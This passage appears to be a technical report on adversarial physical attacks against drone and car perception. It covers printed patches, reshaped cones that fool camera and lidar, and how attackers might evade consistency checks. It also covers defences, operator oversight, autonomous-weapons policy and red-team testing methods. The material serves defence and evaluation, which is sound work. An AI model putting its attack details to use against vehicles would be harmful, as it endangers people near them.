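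Cao and colleagues carried out such a search against self-driving cars that combine a camera with lidar. They altered an object's shape, which affects both sensors, because a sticker changes only its colours and barely affects lidar. They started with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moved points on its surface. At each step, they simulated how the new shape would look to the camera and the lidar, then adjusted it to make the object harder to detect with either sensor. The finished cone looks slightly worn or broken.

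The attack succeeded more than 91% of the time in tests of three types of object, each in 100 recorded driving scenes. A real lidar on a vehicle failed to detect a 3D-printed object in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature set-up with a camera and a lidar, the object escaped detection at 85% to 90% of 20 random positions. In a driving simulator, the car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

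The normal cone is a good control because it rules out the possibility that the car fails to see cones in general. The physical evidence for fooling both sensors together is weaker, because it comes from only 20 positions at a small scale. The researchers also knew the software in full, but keeping it secret would have given the car only modest protection, since objects made for one fusion program fooled another about 75% of the time.

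The study does not show that the same cone could hide a person standing beside it. But *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, describes a way to hide a vehicle from lidar, camera and radar by placing separate objects in chosen positions so that they reflect signals. Adding a third sensor therefore does not guarantee detection either.

A drone could avoid part of this problem by using the lidar's measurements directly. The altered cone misled the neural network that interprets the laser points, but the laser still measured distances to the cone's surface. The delivery drone could abort its landing if anything rises more than 20 cm above the pad, without identifying the object. That rule would detect a cone, whatever its exact shape, but not an object that reflects the laser away from the sensor. It would also produce false alarms over flowerpots and tall grass.

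Thermal cameras have a similar weakness, although most printed patterns do not fool them because ink changes a surface's colour but has little effect on its temperature. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) gets around this by optimising the shape of a patch, which affects both colour and thermal images. One detector may be fooled sooner than the other, so the optimisation has to balance the two scores. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) reports that such patches worked on pedestrians across various distances, angles and postures, and extends the method to vehicles.

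These patches may be less reliable than that suggests. A later study, *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023), says robustness remained a challenge for the earlier method and instead combines a coloured pattern with a cold patch.

In the earlier example of the painted trucks, 12% escaped both detectors because the errors were independent. If the colour detector also missed every truck that the thermal detector missed, 20% would escape. A patch designed to fool both cameras could let even more trucks escape, because it would also raise the thermal detector's error rate.

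### Earlier frames, the map and the route

A person rarely vanishes from a lawn between two frames, so a sudden change in what the camera detects may be an error. The survey of safety monitors describes a check by Kang and colleagues that looks for flickering, meaning objects that keep appearing and disappearing. Another check, by Chen and colleagues, learns how labels normally change over time and which box sizes are usual in different parts of the image.

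Suppose a patch hides a person from the delivery drone in 70% of frames. If the drone waits whenever it has detected a person in any of the last ten frames, and failures are independent, the patch succeeds in only $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%, of ten-frame windows. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the true figure could be much closer to 70%. Moving sideways between frames would help more than taking more frames from the same place. The rule also increases false alarms. If the detector reports a nonexistent person in 0.5% of frames, almost 5% of windows will contain at least one false report.

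*AD$^2$* (2026) trains a classifier to notice inconsistencies between cameras with overlapping views and between successive frames. This should work best when an attacker has tampered with one camera's data, and less well against a printed sheet, which two cameras will usually show in the same place. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) applies a similar check to lidar. It predicts from earlier motion where solid objects should be and compares the prediction with what the software detects, so a false object that appears suddenly fails the check.

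Attackers can also imitate the consistency that these checks look for. Xie and colleagues list two defences in addition to those they tested on drones that follow a target. PhyScout follows distinctive points within a box, and the researchers suggest that an attacker could evade it by adding suitable points to the pattern. PhySense looks at an object's 3D shape, texture and behaviour, and they suggest that an attacker could evade it by imitating human behaviour.

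Comparisons between sensors also depend on accurate timing. At 5 m/s, a delay of 0.2 seconds between two sensors makes their position readings differ by 1 m, even if both are correct. If developers allow for this by ignoring differences of up to 1 m, a misleading printed pattern could shift the camera's position estimate by the same amount without being detected. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) studies attackers who cause such delays on purpose, which probably requires access to the vehicle's electronics.

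A stored map provides evidence from before the attacker arrived. If the map shows a shed 6 m north of the pad and the camera shows only lawn, either the drone is in the wrong place or the map is out of date. An attacker can move a marker much more easily than a shed. Snow, building work and new garden furniture will cause false alarms, so the check should rely on large, permanent features. If the drone updates the map from its own flights, it should not accept a new pad position until the operator confirms it.

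The planned route is even harder for a planted cue to influence, because the operator sends it before take-off. If a marker, tracker or language model suddenly directs the drone to another street, the new direction conflicts with the planned destination, approach path and arrival time.

### Limits on what the drone may do

Fixed limits can work even when the software does not recognise an attack. The delivery drone's flight controller could keep it within 10 m of the pad's coordinates whenever it is below 30 m, cap its final descent at 1 m/s, and keep the motors running until sensors confirm contact with the ground. A misleading cue could still shift the landing by a few metres, but it could not make the drone land in the next street.

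The speed cap reduces the harm when every other check fails. A drone that lands at $v$ metres per second hits as hard as one that falls freely from a height of $v^2/2g$, where $g$ is 9.8 m/s². At 1 m/s that height is about 5 cm, and at 3 m/s about 46 cm. A slower descent also gives anyone below more time to move, but uses more battery.

These limits work only if the camera software cannot change them. They should run in the flight controller or on a separate processor, and use a position calculated without the camera. Otherwise a copied marker could shift the drone's estimate of its own position and move the permitted area along with it. For the same reason, drones that follow a target need a minimum following distance, measured by a separate range sensor.

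Limits can also conflict. A drone that must stay within 10 m of the pad and at least 5 m from every person may have nowhere to go if a group gathers below. Developers have to decide in advance which limit the drone may break. Letting it climb straight up is usually the safest exception, as long as there are no branches or cables overhead.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a planted cue appears in one of every 10,000 of the delivery drone's landings. A combined check catches 95% of the cues and raises a false alarm in 1% of honest landings. In a million landings:

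| | Landings | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With a planted cue | 100 | 95 |
| Honest | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 are correct, or about 0.94%. For half the alarms to be correct, the check could raise only about one false alarm in every 10,500 landings without an attack.

The check may still be worth having, because it cuts the number of cues that get through from 100 to five. If each interruption costs the operator $2 in time and battery wear, the alarms cost about $20,000 per million landings, or $213 for each cue caught. That is cheap for preventing a drone from coming down on someone, but expensive for keeping a parcel off the wrong lawn.

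A second check after each alarm can remove many false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first check and its errors are independent, the two checks together still detect about 90 of the 100 cues and leave only about 100 false alarms, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are correct. But glare or rain may well cause errors in both checks. If the second check repeats 20% of the first one's false alarms, about 2,000 remain, and only 4.3% of alarms are correct.

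The second check also lets through five cues that the first one caught. That loss outweighs the gain where a mistake could injure someone, so if one sensor detects a person on the pad, the drone should stop landing even if the other sensor does not.

### Climb, hover, return or ask

*Climbing* is a good response to most alarms near the ground. It takes the drone away from people and changes the camera's view, which may weaken the misleading cue. Planted text misled a ground vehicle in most trials at 1 m, but much less often at 5 m. Climbing a few metres and moving sideways also makes the drone less likely to repeat its error when it looks again.

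*Hovering* gives slow checks time to run, but leaves the drone where the attacker expects it. At 4 m, it is well within range of a net gun. *Returning* ends the exposure but forfeits one delivery. *Asking an operator* makes sense when the drone can wait safely and the operator can see well enough to help.

An attacker who cannot make a drone land in the wrong place may instead try to make it refuse to land. Each refusal benefits a rival who wants the delivery service to fail, or a neighbour who dislikes the noise. No visual check can prevent this, but the operator can make sure that a refusal causes no more than one failed delivery. If each new attempt takes a minute and the drone has five spare minutes of battery, five refusals could force it to land wherever it is, so it should retry only once.

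Refusing to proceed can also be dangerous. Cao and colleagues note that a car that brakes in time for an obstacle may still be hit from behind. A drone with a failing battery cannot keep refusing to land on suspicious roofs, and has to choose the least dangerous one.

Recording alarms by address helps operators find repeated attacks. If false alarms occurred independently in 1% of landings, the chance of three in a row at one address would be one in a million. Such a run could have a harmless cause, such as a pond that reflects the sun every afternoon, but the operator should inspect the site either way.

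### What an operator can and cannot see

Human approval is a useful check because people and models tend to make different mistakes. To a person, an adversarial patch usually looks like a brightly patterned sheet, and an operator can recognise that a sheet on a roof is out of place. The operator can also guess that a sign saying a crowded roof is clear is false, or phone the customer to ask whether the landing mat has moved.

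Poor video removes part of this advantage. From 40 m up, a person 0.5 m wide spans 12.5 pixels in the delivery drone's camera. If the radio link carries video at a quarter of that resolution, the person spans only about three pixels in the operator's view. The drone should therefore send a full-resolution still image of the area in question, even if it takes a few seconds to arrive.

The operator has those seconds only if the drone stops first. If it keeps descending from 4 m at 1 m/s, the operator has four seconds to look, decide and reply. With 10,000 landings in a ten-hour day, the 1% false-alarm rate produces about one alarm every six minutes. One person could handle that rate, but low sun might trigger dozens in the same half hour.

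Operators' habits are harder to design around. When fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine, an operator who dismisses every alarm without looking is right more than 99% of the time. On a strike drone, the targets the software proposes are usually right, so the operator learns to accept them instead.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested this second danger in two experiments. Participants had to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulated, deliberately uncertain visual task while a robot gave its opinion. The robot disagreed at random, so its disagreement contained no information about the right answer, but participants reversed their identifications in response. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen. Participants trusted the most humanlike version only modestly more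 than the least humanlike one.

This is strong evidence against the popular remedy of having operators form their own opinion before they see the machine's, because the participants had already made a judgement and still changed it. A better procedure would record the operator's first answer and cancel the action if the machine's answer conflicts with it. However, the experiments took place in a simulation, and trained operators who know a system's faults may be less swayed by its answers.

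In *Robots in the moral loop*, a study with military participants, people often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none who had the robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. This does not necessarily contradict the results above, because the participants were discussing ethical advice and the evidence is what they wrote about their reasons. People may distrust a machine's morals and still rely on it to identify what is in a blurred picture. The visual task is the closer match for planted cues.

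Operators can also review only what the software shows them. If a patch makes the detector miss a person on the pad, the operator gets no alarm. Randomly inspecting landings that raised no alarm would catch some of these errors, and planting known cues in some images would test whether operators are still paying attention.

### When jamming cuts the link

An attacker can jam the radio while placing a misleading cue, so the drone raises an alarm but gets no answer. The delivery drone should treat silence as a refusal and fly home. Jamming can then cancel deliveries, but it cannot get a doubtful landing approved. If the jammer also blocks satellite navigation, the drone needs another way home, such as matching the ground to a stored map, or a safe landing site it can reach by inertial navigation before position errors grow too large.

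For weapons, the same choice has a military drawback, because a drone that turns back whenever it loses contact is easy to stop. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that AI takes control of many drones in Ukraine for the last 500 metres. A drone flying at 20 m/s covers that distance in 25 seconds, long enough for a person walking at 1.5 m/s to move about 37 m. An approval given before the AI takes over may therefore no longer fit the scene when the drone arrives.

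What the operator approved also matters, because choosing an area gives no protection against a planted cue within it. Policy discussions distinguish between a human *in the loop*, who makes the decision, a human *on the loop*, who supervises and can intervene, and a human *out of the loop*. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) warns that these are not agreed legal categories. It reports that in the July strike in Zaporizhzhia, operators directed the drone to a gas station and the software selected the object there.

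### What US policy requires of human judgement

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike. It permits autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve most of them before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include some operator-supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against incoming attacks.

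Several of its more specific rules are relevant to planted cues. Weapons must work against adversaries who adapt and take realistic countermeasures, and those with AI must withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from the operator. The controls must show the system's status and make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the machine's. A weapon that went through senior review needs another if the expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. New camouflage designed to defeat a drone's detector could be such a change.

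The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not apply to the delivery drone's operator, but the rule about time and area would suit a civil drone well.

Critics object mainly to the word "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) argues that the 2023 revision missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version. Flexible wording is useful in practice because a missile-defence gun leaves less time for judgement than a slow drone does. But it sets no minimum response time, image quality or approval procedure for testers to check.

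A draft law that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 is more precise. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would require operator supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, fail-safe manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. Manual control is of little use once jamming has cut the link, but the records would help investigators find out whether a planted cue caused a mistake.

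Meanwhile, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June to update the directive. The deadline passed in early September, but no new text seems to be public. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid update could put American and allied forces at risk, and asked what he would do if the changes shortened testing or restricted human judgement.

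The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April, points towards less direct human control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine's vision of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Human monitoring is a weaker safeguard against planted cues than human approval, because the action continues if the monitor is distracted, overloaded or cut off.

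## Testing whether a hardened drone resists planted cues

A defence that protects a detector in the laboratory may not protect a drone in flight. To find out, testers first decide which attacker to guard against and which outcomes count as harmful. They then test in simulation, with printed cues on the ground, and finally in flight, while a second team tries to beat the defences.

### What the attacker knows, can print and can reach

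Testers begin with a *threat model*, a written statement of what they assume about the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. Two of the goals it describes fit the delivery drone well. An *integrity* attack produces a wrong result that suits the attacker, such as landing on a copied marker. An *availability* attack stops the service, for example with a printed sheet that keeps the drone from landing.

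One attacker capability that Vassilev and colleagues list is *query access*, which means the attacker can give the model inputs and see its outputs. A neighbour who watches deliveries sees perhaps one output per flight, while somebody who buys the same drone can show it thousands of patterns in a garage. Testers should therefore assume at least query access for any drone on general sale. They should also run a white-box test, which Vassilev and colleagues treat as the way to measure the worst case.

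A threat model for the delivery drone might look like this:

| | Assumption in the test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Model weights, thresholds and every safety check | Nothing |
| Printing | Up to two sheets, each up to 2 m square, in ordinary inks | Larger sheets and patterned clothing |
| Reach | Gardens and roofs within 20 m of the pad | Someone who moves or covers the pad |
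| Other tools | None | Jammers, lasers and projectors |

### The harmful outcome for a whole flight

A missed detection is harmful only if the drone then does something dangerous, so testers define harm by what the drone does. For the delivery drone, a flight could count as harmful if the drone descends below 4 m with a person within 2 m of the spot beneath it, lands more than 1 m from the pad, or hits anything. Testers should count refused deliveries separately, because an availability attack aims to cause them.

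Testers need to set these limits before the first flight, or they may be tempted to excuse a near miss. They should also record how close the drone came to each limit. If a cue regularly brings the aircraft down to 4.2 m above a person, the safety margin is small even though no flight counts as harmful.

### From frames to flights

Take again the patch that hides a person in 70% of frames, and suppose that the drone stops its descent at the first detection. If frames were independent, the chance that the patch hides the person in all of 30 frames would be

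$$0.7^{30} \approx 0.00002$$

or about 2 in 100,000. But light and weather can affect a whole descent. The patch might work throughout every descent in bright sun and never under cloud. If 70% of descents take place in sun, it still hides the person in 70% of frames, but it now beats the drone in 70% of flights. The frame rate is the same in both cases, so only flights can show which one applies.

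A cue with a low success rate per frame can still be a serious risk if one false reading is enough to make the drone act. If a cue works in 5% of frames and each frame is independent, it has a 79% chance of working at least once in 30 frames.

### Why laboratory attacks often failed on real cars

The best evidence on this gap comes from cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. They used three published methods to compute patterns that hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from two public detectors. They first reproduced the attacks in the original papers' settings, with success rates of 60% to 99%, so poor copies are unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

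They drove the cars past the printed signs three times for each combination of car, sign, method and detector. In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two, it hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% against models other than the ones used to compute the patterns.

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to memory. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, removed it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four models still responded as if the sign were there. With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed at every moment of the approach, while one who wants the car to see a false sign has to succeed only once. If the attack works equally well at all distances, their formulas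 reduce to

$$P_{\text{hide}} = f^{m}, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-f)^{m}, \qquad m = \frac{d}{v\,t}$$

Here $f$ is the share of frames in which the attack works, $d$ is the distance from which the car can normally detect the sign, $v$ is the car's speed, and $t$ is the time it needs to memorise a sign. This makes $m$ the number of separate chances the car has to memorise the sign. If $f$ is 50% and the car has five chances, an attack that hides a real sign succeeds 3% of the time, while one that shows a false sign succeeds 97% of the time.

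Under this rule, weak spots in an attack can greatly lower its estimated success rate. One of the three methods hid a stop sign from a known model in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 m. When Wang and colleagues applied their full formula, which allows for such differences, the estimated success rate fell to 6.6%.

But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Patterns computed on public detectors probably also transferred poorly to the cars' own models.

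The slow test speed may have made hiding a sign look harder than it is on the road. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. If a car detects signs from 30 m and memorises them in one second, it has about 13 chances to memorise a sign at 5 mph but two at 30 mph. An attack that succeeds against 90% of those chances would hide the sign in 24% of approaches at the lower speed and 79% at the higher one.

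An earlier study, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reported that its signs consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving. This is compatible with the later results, because attacks can have a low average success rate across many products and still work consistently on one of them.

Testers should try both patterns that hide a person from the drone and patterns that make it detect a person who isn't there, because a defense against the first can make the second more harmful. If a delivery drone keeps every person it detects during a descent in memory, hiding someone with a pattern is harder. But a false detection in a single frame could then block the landing for as long as it stays in memory.

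### Simulation, then printed cues, then flights

In simulation, testers can run thousands of descents with different wind, sun, heights and cue positions to find weak spots and discard cues that never work. But a good result in simulation is poor evidence of safety. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* compared nine defences on computer-generated images and then on people wearing the printed clothes. The filter Jedi ranked first on the computer-generated images of the outfit in the paper's title but fifth on the real outfit, which hid its wearer in 87.5% of frames.

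For the ground tests, the team mounts the drone's own camera and computer on a mast or crane above the printed cues. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches at distances of 3, 6 and 9 m, at five light levels, and from angles up to 90° to either side. The patches became less effective with distance. Defences did worst within 30° of head-on, where average precision was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. Averaging over all angles would obscure this weakness. For a sheet on the ground, head-on means directly above, where a drone is at the end of its landing.

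At every stage, testers need three versions of each scene: one without a cue, one with the computed print, and one with an arbitrary print of the same size as a control.

Ground tests are good for comparing many conditions. Five heights, five angles, three light levels and four cues make 300 combinations, which can be tested in a few days with a camera on a mast. But this setup does not reproduce the drone's motion, braking or memory, so the worst few combinations should also be tested in flight.

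Flights should start far enough away for the drone to encounter the cue as it would on a real delivery. A mannequin can stand in for a person, with a heater inside if the drone has a thermal camera. A safety pilot takes over at a preset height, and testers record what the drone was about to do. They should fly the three versions in random order so that changing sunlight does not favour one of them.

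### Attack by a second team

People who build a defence tend to test it against the attacks they designed it to stop. A second team therefore needs the model weights, source code, thresholds and enough time to design an attack on this drone.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined 13 classifier defences from leading machine-learning conferences and broke all of them, at least in part. Nearly all the developers had already tried adaptive attacks, which are meant to target a specific defence. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an older defence without changing it to suit the new one.

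The successful attacks were mostly simpler than the ones the defences' developers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its code, looked for the part the defence depended on, and built an attack around it. One defence, for example, used a network component whose output jumps when the image changes slightly, so an attacker gets no useful gradient. When gradients didn't help, the researchers could sometimes use methods that need only the model's scores or final answers.

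They also found that many developers had given their attacks the wrong goal, so even a perfect search would not have fooled the model. A drone team could make the same mistake by minimising a detector's average score when the landing software reacts to the highest score.

The result shows that a developer's own adaptive test is weak evidence. It does not mean that every patch defence will fail, because Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, and all of them dealt with digital changes to a model's input instead of printed patches. Tramèr and colleagues also conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, so a standard library of hostile patterns cannot replace the second team.

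In the clothing study, a recent example from vision, one detector had undergone adversarial training. Clothes designed to fool an undefended detector hid their wearers from the trained one in only 5.5% of frames, but clothes designed to fool the trained detector hid them in 76.6%. A maker who tested only the first set could have claimed about 95% protection. The detector had trained only on faint noise spread over the whole image, so one also trained on patches might do better. The frames also showed only two people, seen from roughly eye level.

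An attacker may not need to know which defence a drone uses. The researchers designed one outfit to fool three versions of the detector at once, and it hid its wearers from each of the nine defended detectors in at least 64.8% of frames.

The second team should also test patch sizes the developers didn't plan for. In the same study, a defence that limits unusually strong signals inside the network kept average precision above 53% against patches of the usual size, compared with 37% for the undefended detector. When the patches were 1.5 times as wide and computed to beat the defence, its advantage disappeared.

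*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives two rules that are useful for these tests. Testers must design the attack after the defence is finished, and design a new one whenever the defence changes. They should also count an image as a successful attack if any of the attacks works on it, instead of averaging each attack's results over all images. If two patches each work in 30% of scenes, but never in the same ones, the average success rate is 30%, but an attacker who can choose the patch to suit the scene succeeds in 60%.

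### Clean performance

A robustness figure means little without a measure of how the drone performs when nobody attacks it, because a drone that refuses every landing also resists every planted cue. Vassilev and colleagues describe an inherent trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

The test should also include harmless patterns, because a defense can make detection worse when they appear. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* reports results for rendered images of people wearing random textures. The detector's average precision was 88.5% without a defense and 48.5% with the patch filter SAC in front of it.

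For the delivery drone, testers should report the share of deliveries completed, the share of people missed, and the extra time and battery used. They must use the same thresholds as in the attack flights. Otherwise a maker could set a cautious threshold for the security test and a permissive one for the delivery test, and publish two good figures that no drone achieves with the same settings.

Testers need many flights to measure precisely how the drone performs without planted cues. If it wrongly refuses about 1.5% of landings, they need roughly 2,300 flights to estimate that rate to within half a percentage point. Most of these can be routine deliveries.

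### How many flights are enough

If $n$ independent flights produce no harmful outcome, the highest true rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Flights without harm | Highest true rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 30 flights without harm, a planted cue could still work almost one time in ten. A cue that works one time in 20 would go unnoticed in 21% of such tests. Ruling out a success rate of 1% takes about 300 flights without harm, or 50 hours of flying at ten minutes each. If one flight ends in harm, the team needs about 470 flights in total to rule out the same rate.

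In the car study, Wang and colleagues write that they could not calculate statistical significance for single combinations, because the three runs always agreed. The formula above can be used even when all runs agree. By that formula, three failed attacks out of three are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%. The researchers had good reason to stop at three runs, since testing one car took over two hours. Thirty runs per sign would have taken at least ten hours, and the light would have changed completely during that time.

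Flights over the same sheet on the same afternoon are not fully independent, and they provide little evidence about other sheets or other weather. A team could take the three strongest cues from the ground tests and test each in 100 flights spread over several days. If none of the 300 flights causes harm, the team has ruled out an average harm rate of 1% or more across the three cues. But an attacker will use whichever cue works best, and 100 flights without harm only rule out a rate of 3% or more for any one cue.

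If a cue succeeds and the developers fix the weakness, the count of harmless flights restarts from zero, because the earlier flights tested software that the drone no longer runs.

### What official guidance asks for

Vassilev and colleagues state that developers need to evaluate defences "against strong adaptive attacks". They regard adversarial training, certified methods and formal verification as the most promising defences, but point out that each either reduces accuracy or requires a great deal of computation. NIST's guidance is voluntary, and the taxonomy does not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the use. Testers can adopt its vocabulary and use adaptive attacks, but they have to choose the pass mark themselves.

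In a 2026 paper for a regional meeting of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes AI assurance as evidence that a system does its job safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". This includes robustness testing, performance monitoring and configuration control, which means tracking exactly which software version is in use. Configuration control is useful when testing resistance to planted cues because a new model can invalidate an old test.

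A maker might limit the declared operational domain to clear weather, level lawns and surroundings without planted cues, and then test the drone thoroughly without ever showing it a hostile pattern. The tester should insist that the domain include planted cues up to a stated size.

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on AI gives detailed guidance for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A delivery drone that lands with nobody watching fits better in Level 3, "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) proposed extending the guidance to that level in Issue 03 and took comments until 12 August.

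EASA is also turning the guidance into rules. Its proposal, NPA 2025-07, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the agency invited comments from both crewed and uncrewed aviation, and calls the proposal a first step. For now, a drone maker can cite this work as a framework for organising evidence, but testers still have to decide which cues to plant, which outcomes count as harmful and how many flights to run.

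### Questions for judging a maker's claim

1. What did the attacker know? If the answer is "nothing about our model", ask what happens after somebody takes a drone apart.
2. How large were the cues, how many were in view at once, and where could the attacker put them?
3. Does the success rate refer to frames, to detections or to whole flights?
4. Which outcomes counted as harmful, and did the maker decide this before testing?
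5. Who designed the attacks, and did they have the weights, code and thresholds of the finished defence?
6. Did the team attack the whole drone, including its other sensors and its landing rules, or only the detector?
7. Did the tests include attempts to make the drone see something false as well as attempts to hide something?
8. What happened with an arbitrary print of the same size?
9. How many flights did the team make with the strongest cue, on how many days, and what is the highest rate of harm that the result still allows?
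10. How many ordinary deliveries does the drone complete, and how many people does it miss, at the same settings?
11. Which software version did the team test, and has the maker changed it since?
12. Will the maker let an outside team repeat the attack and publish the result?
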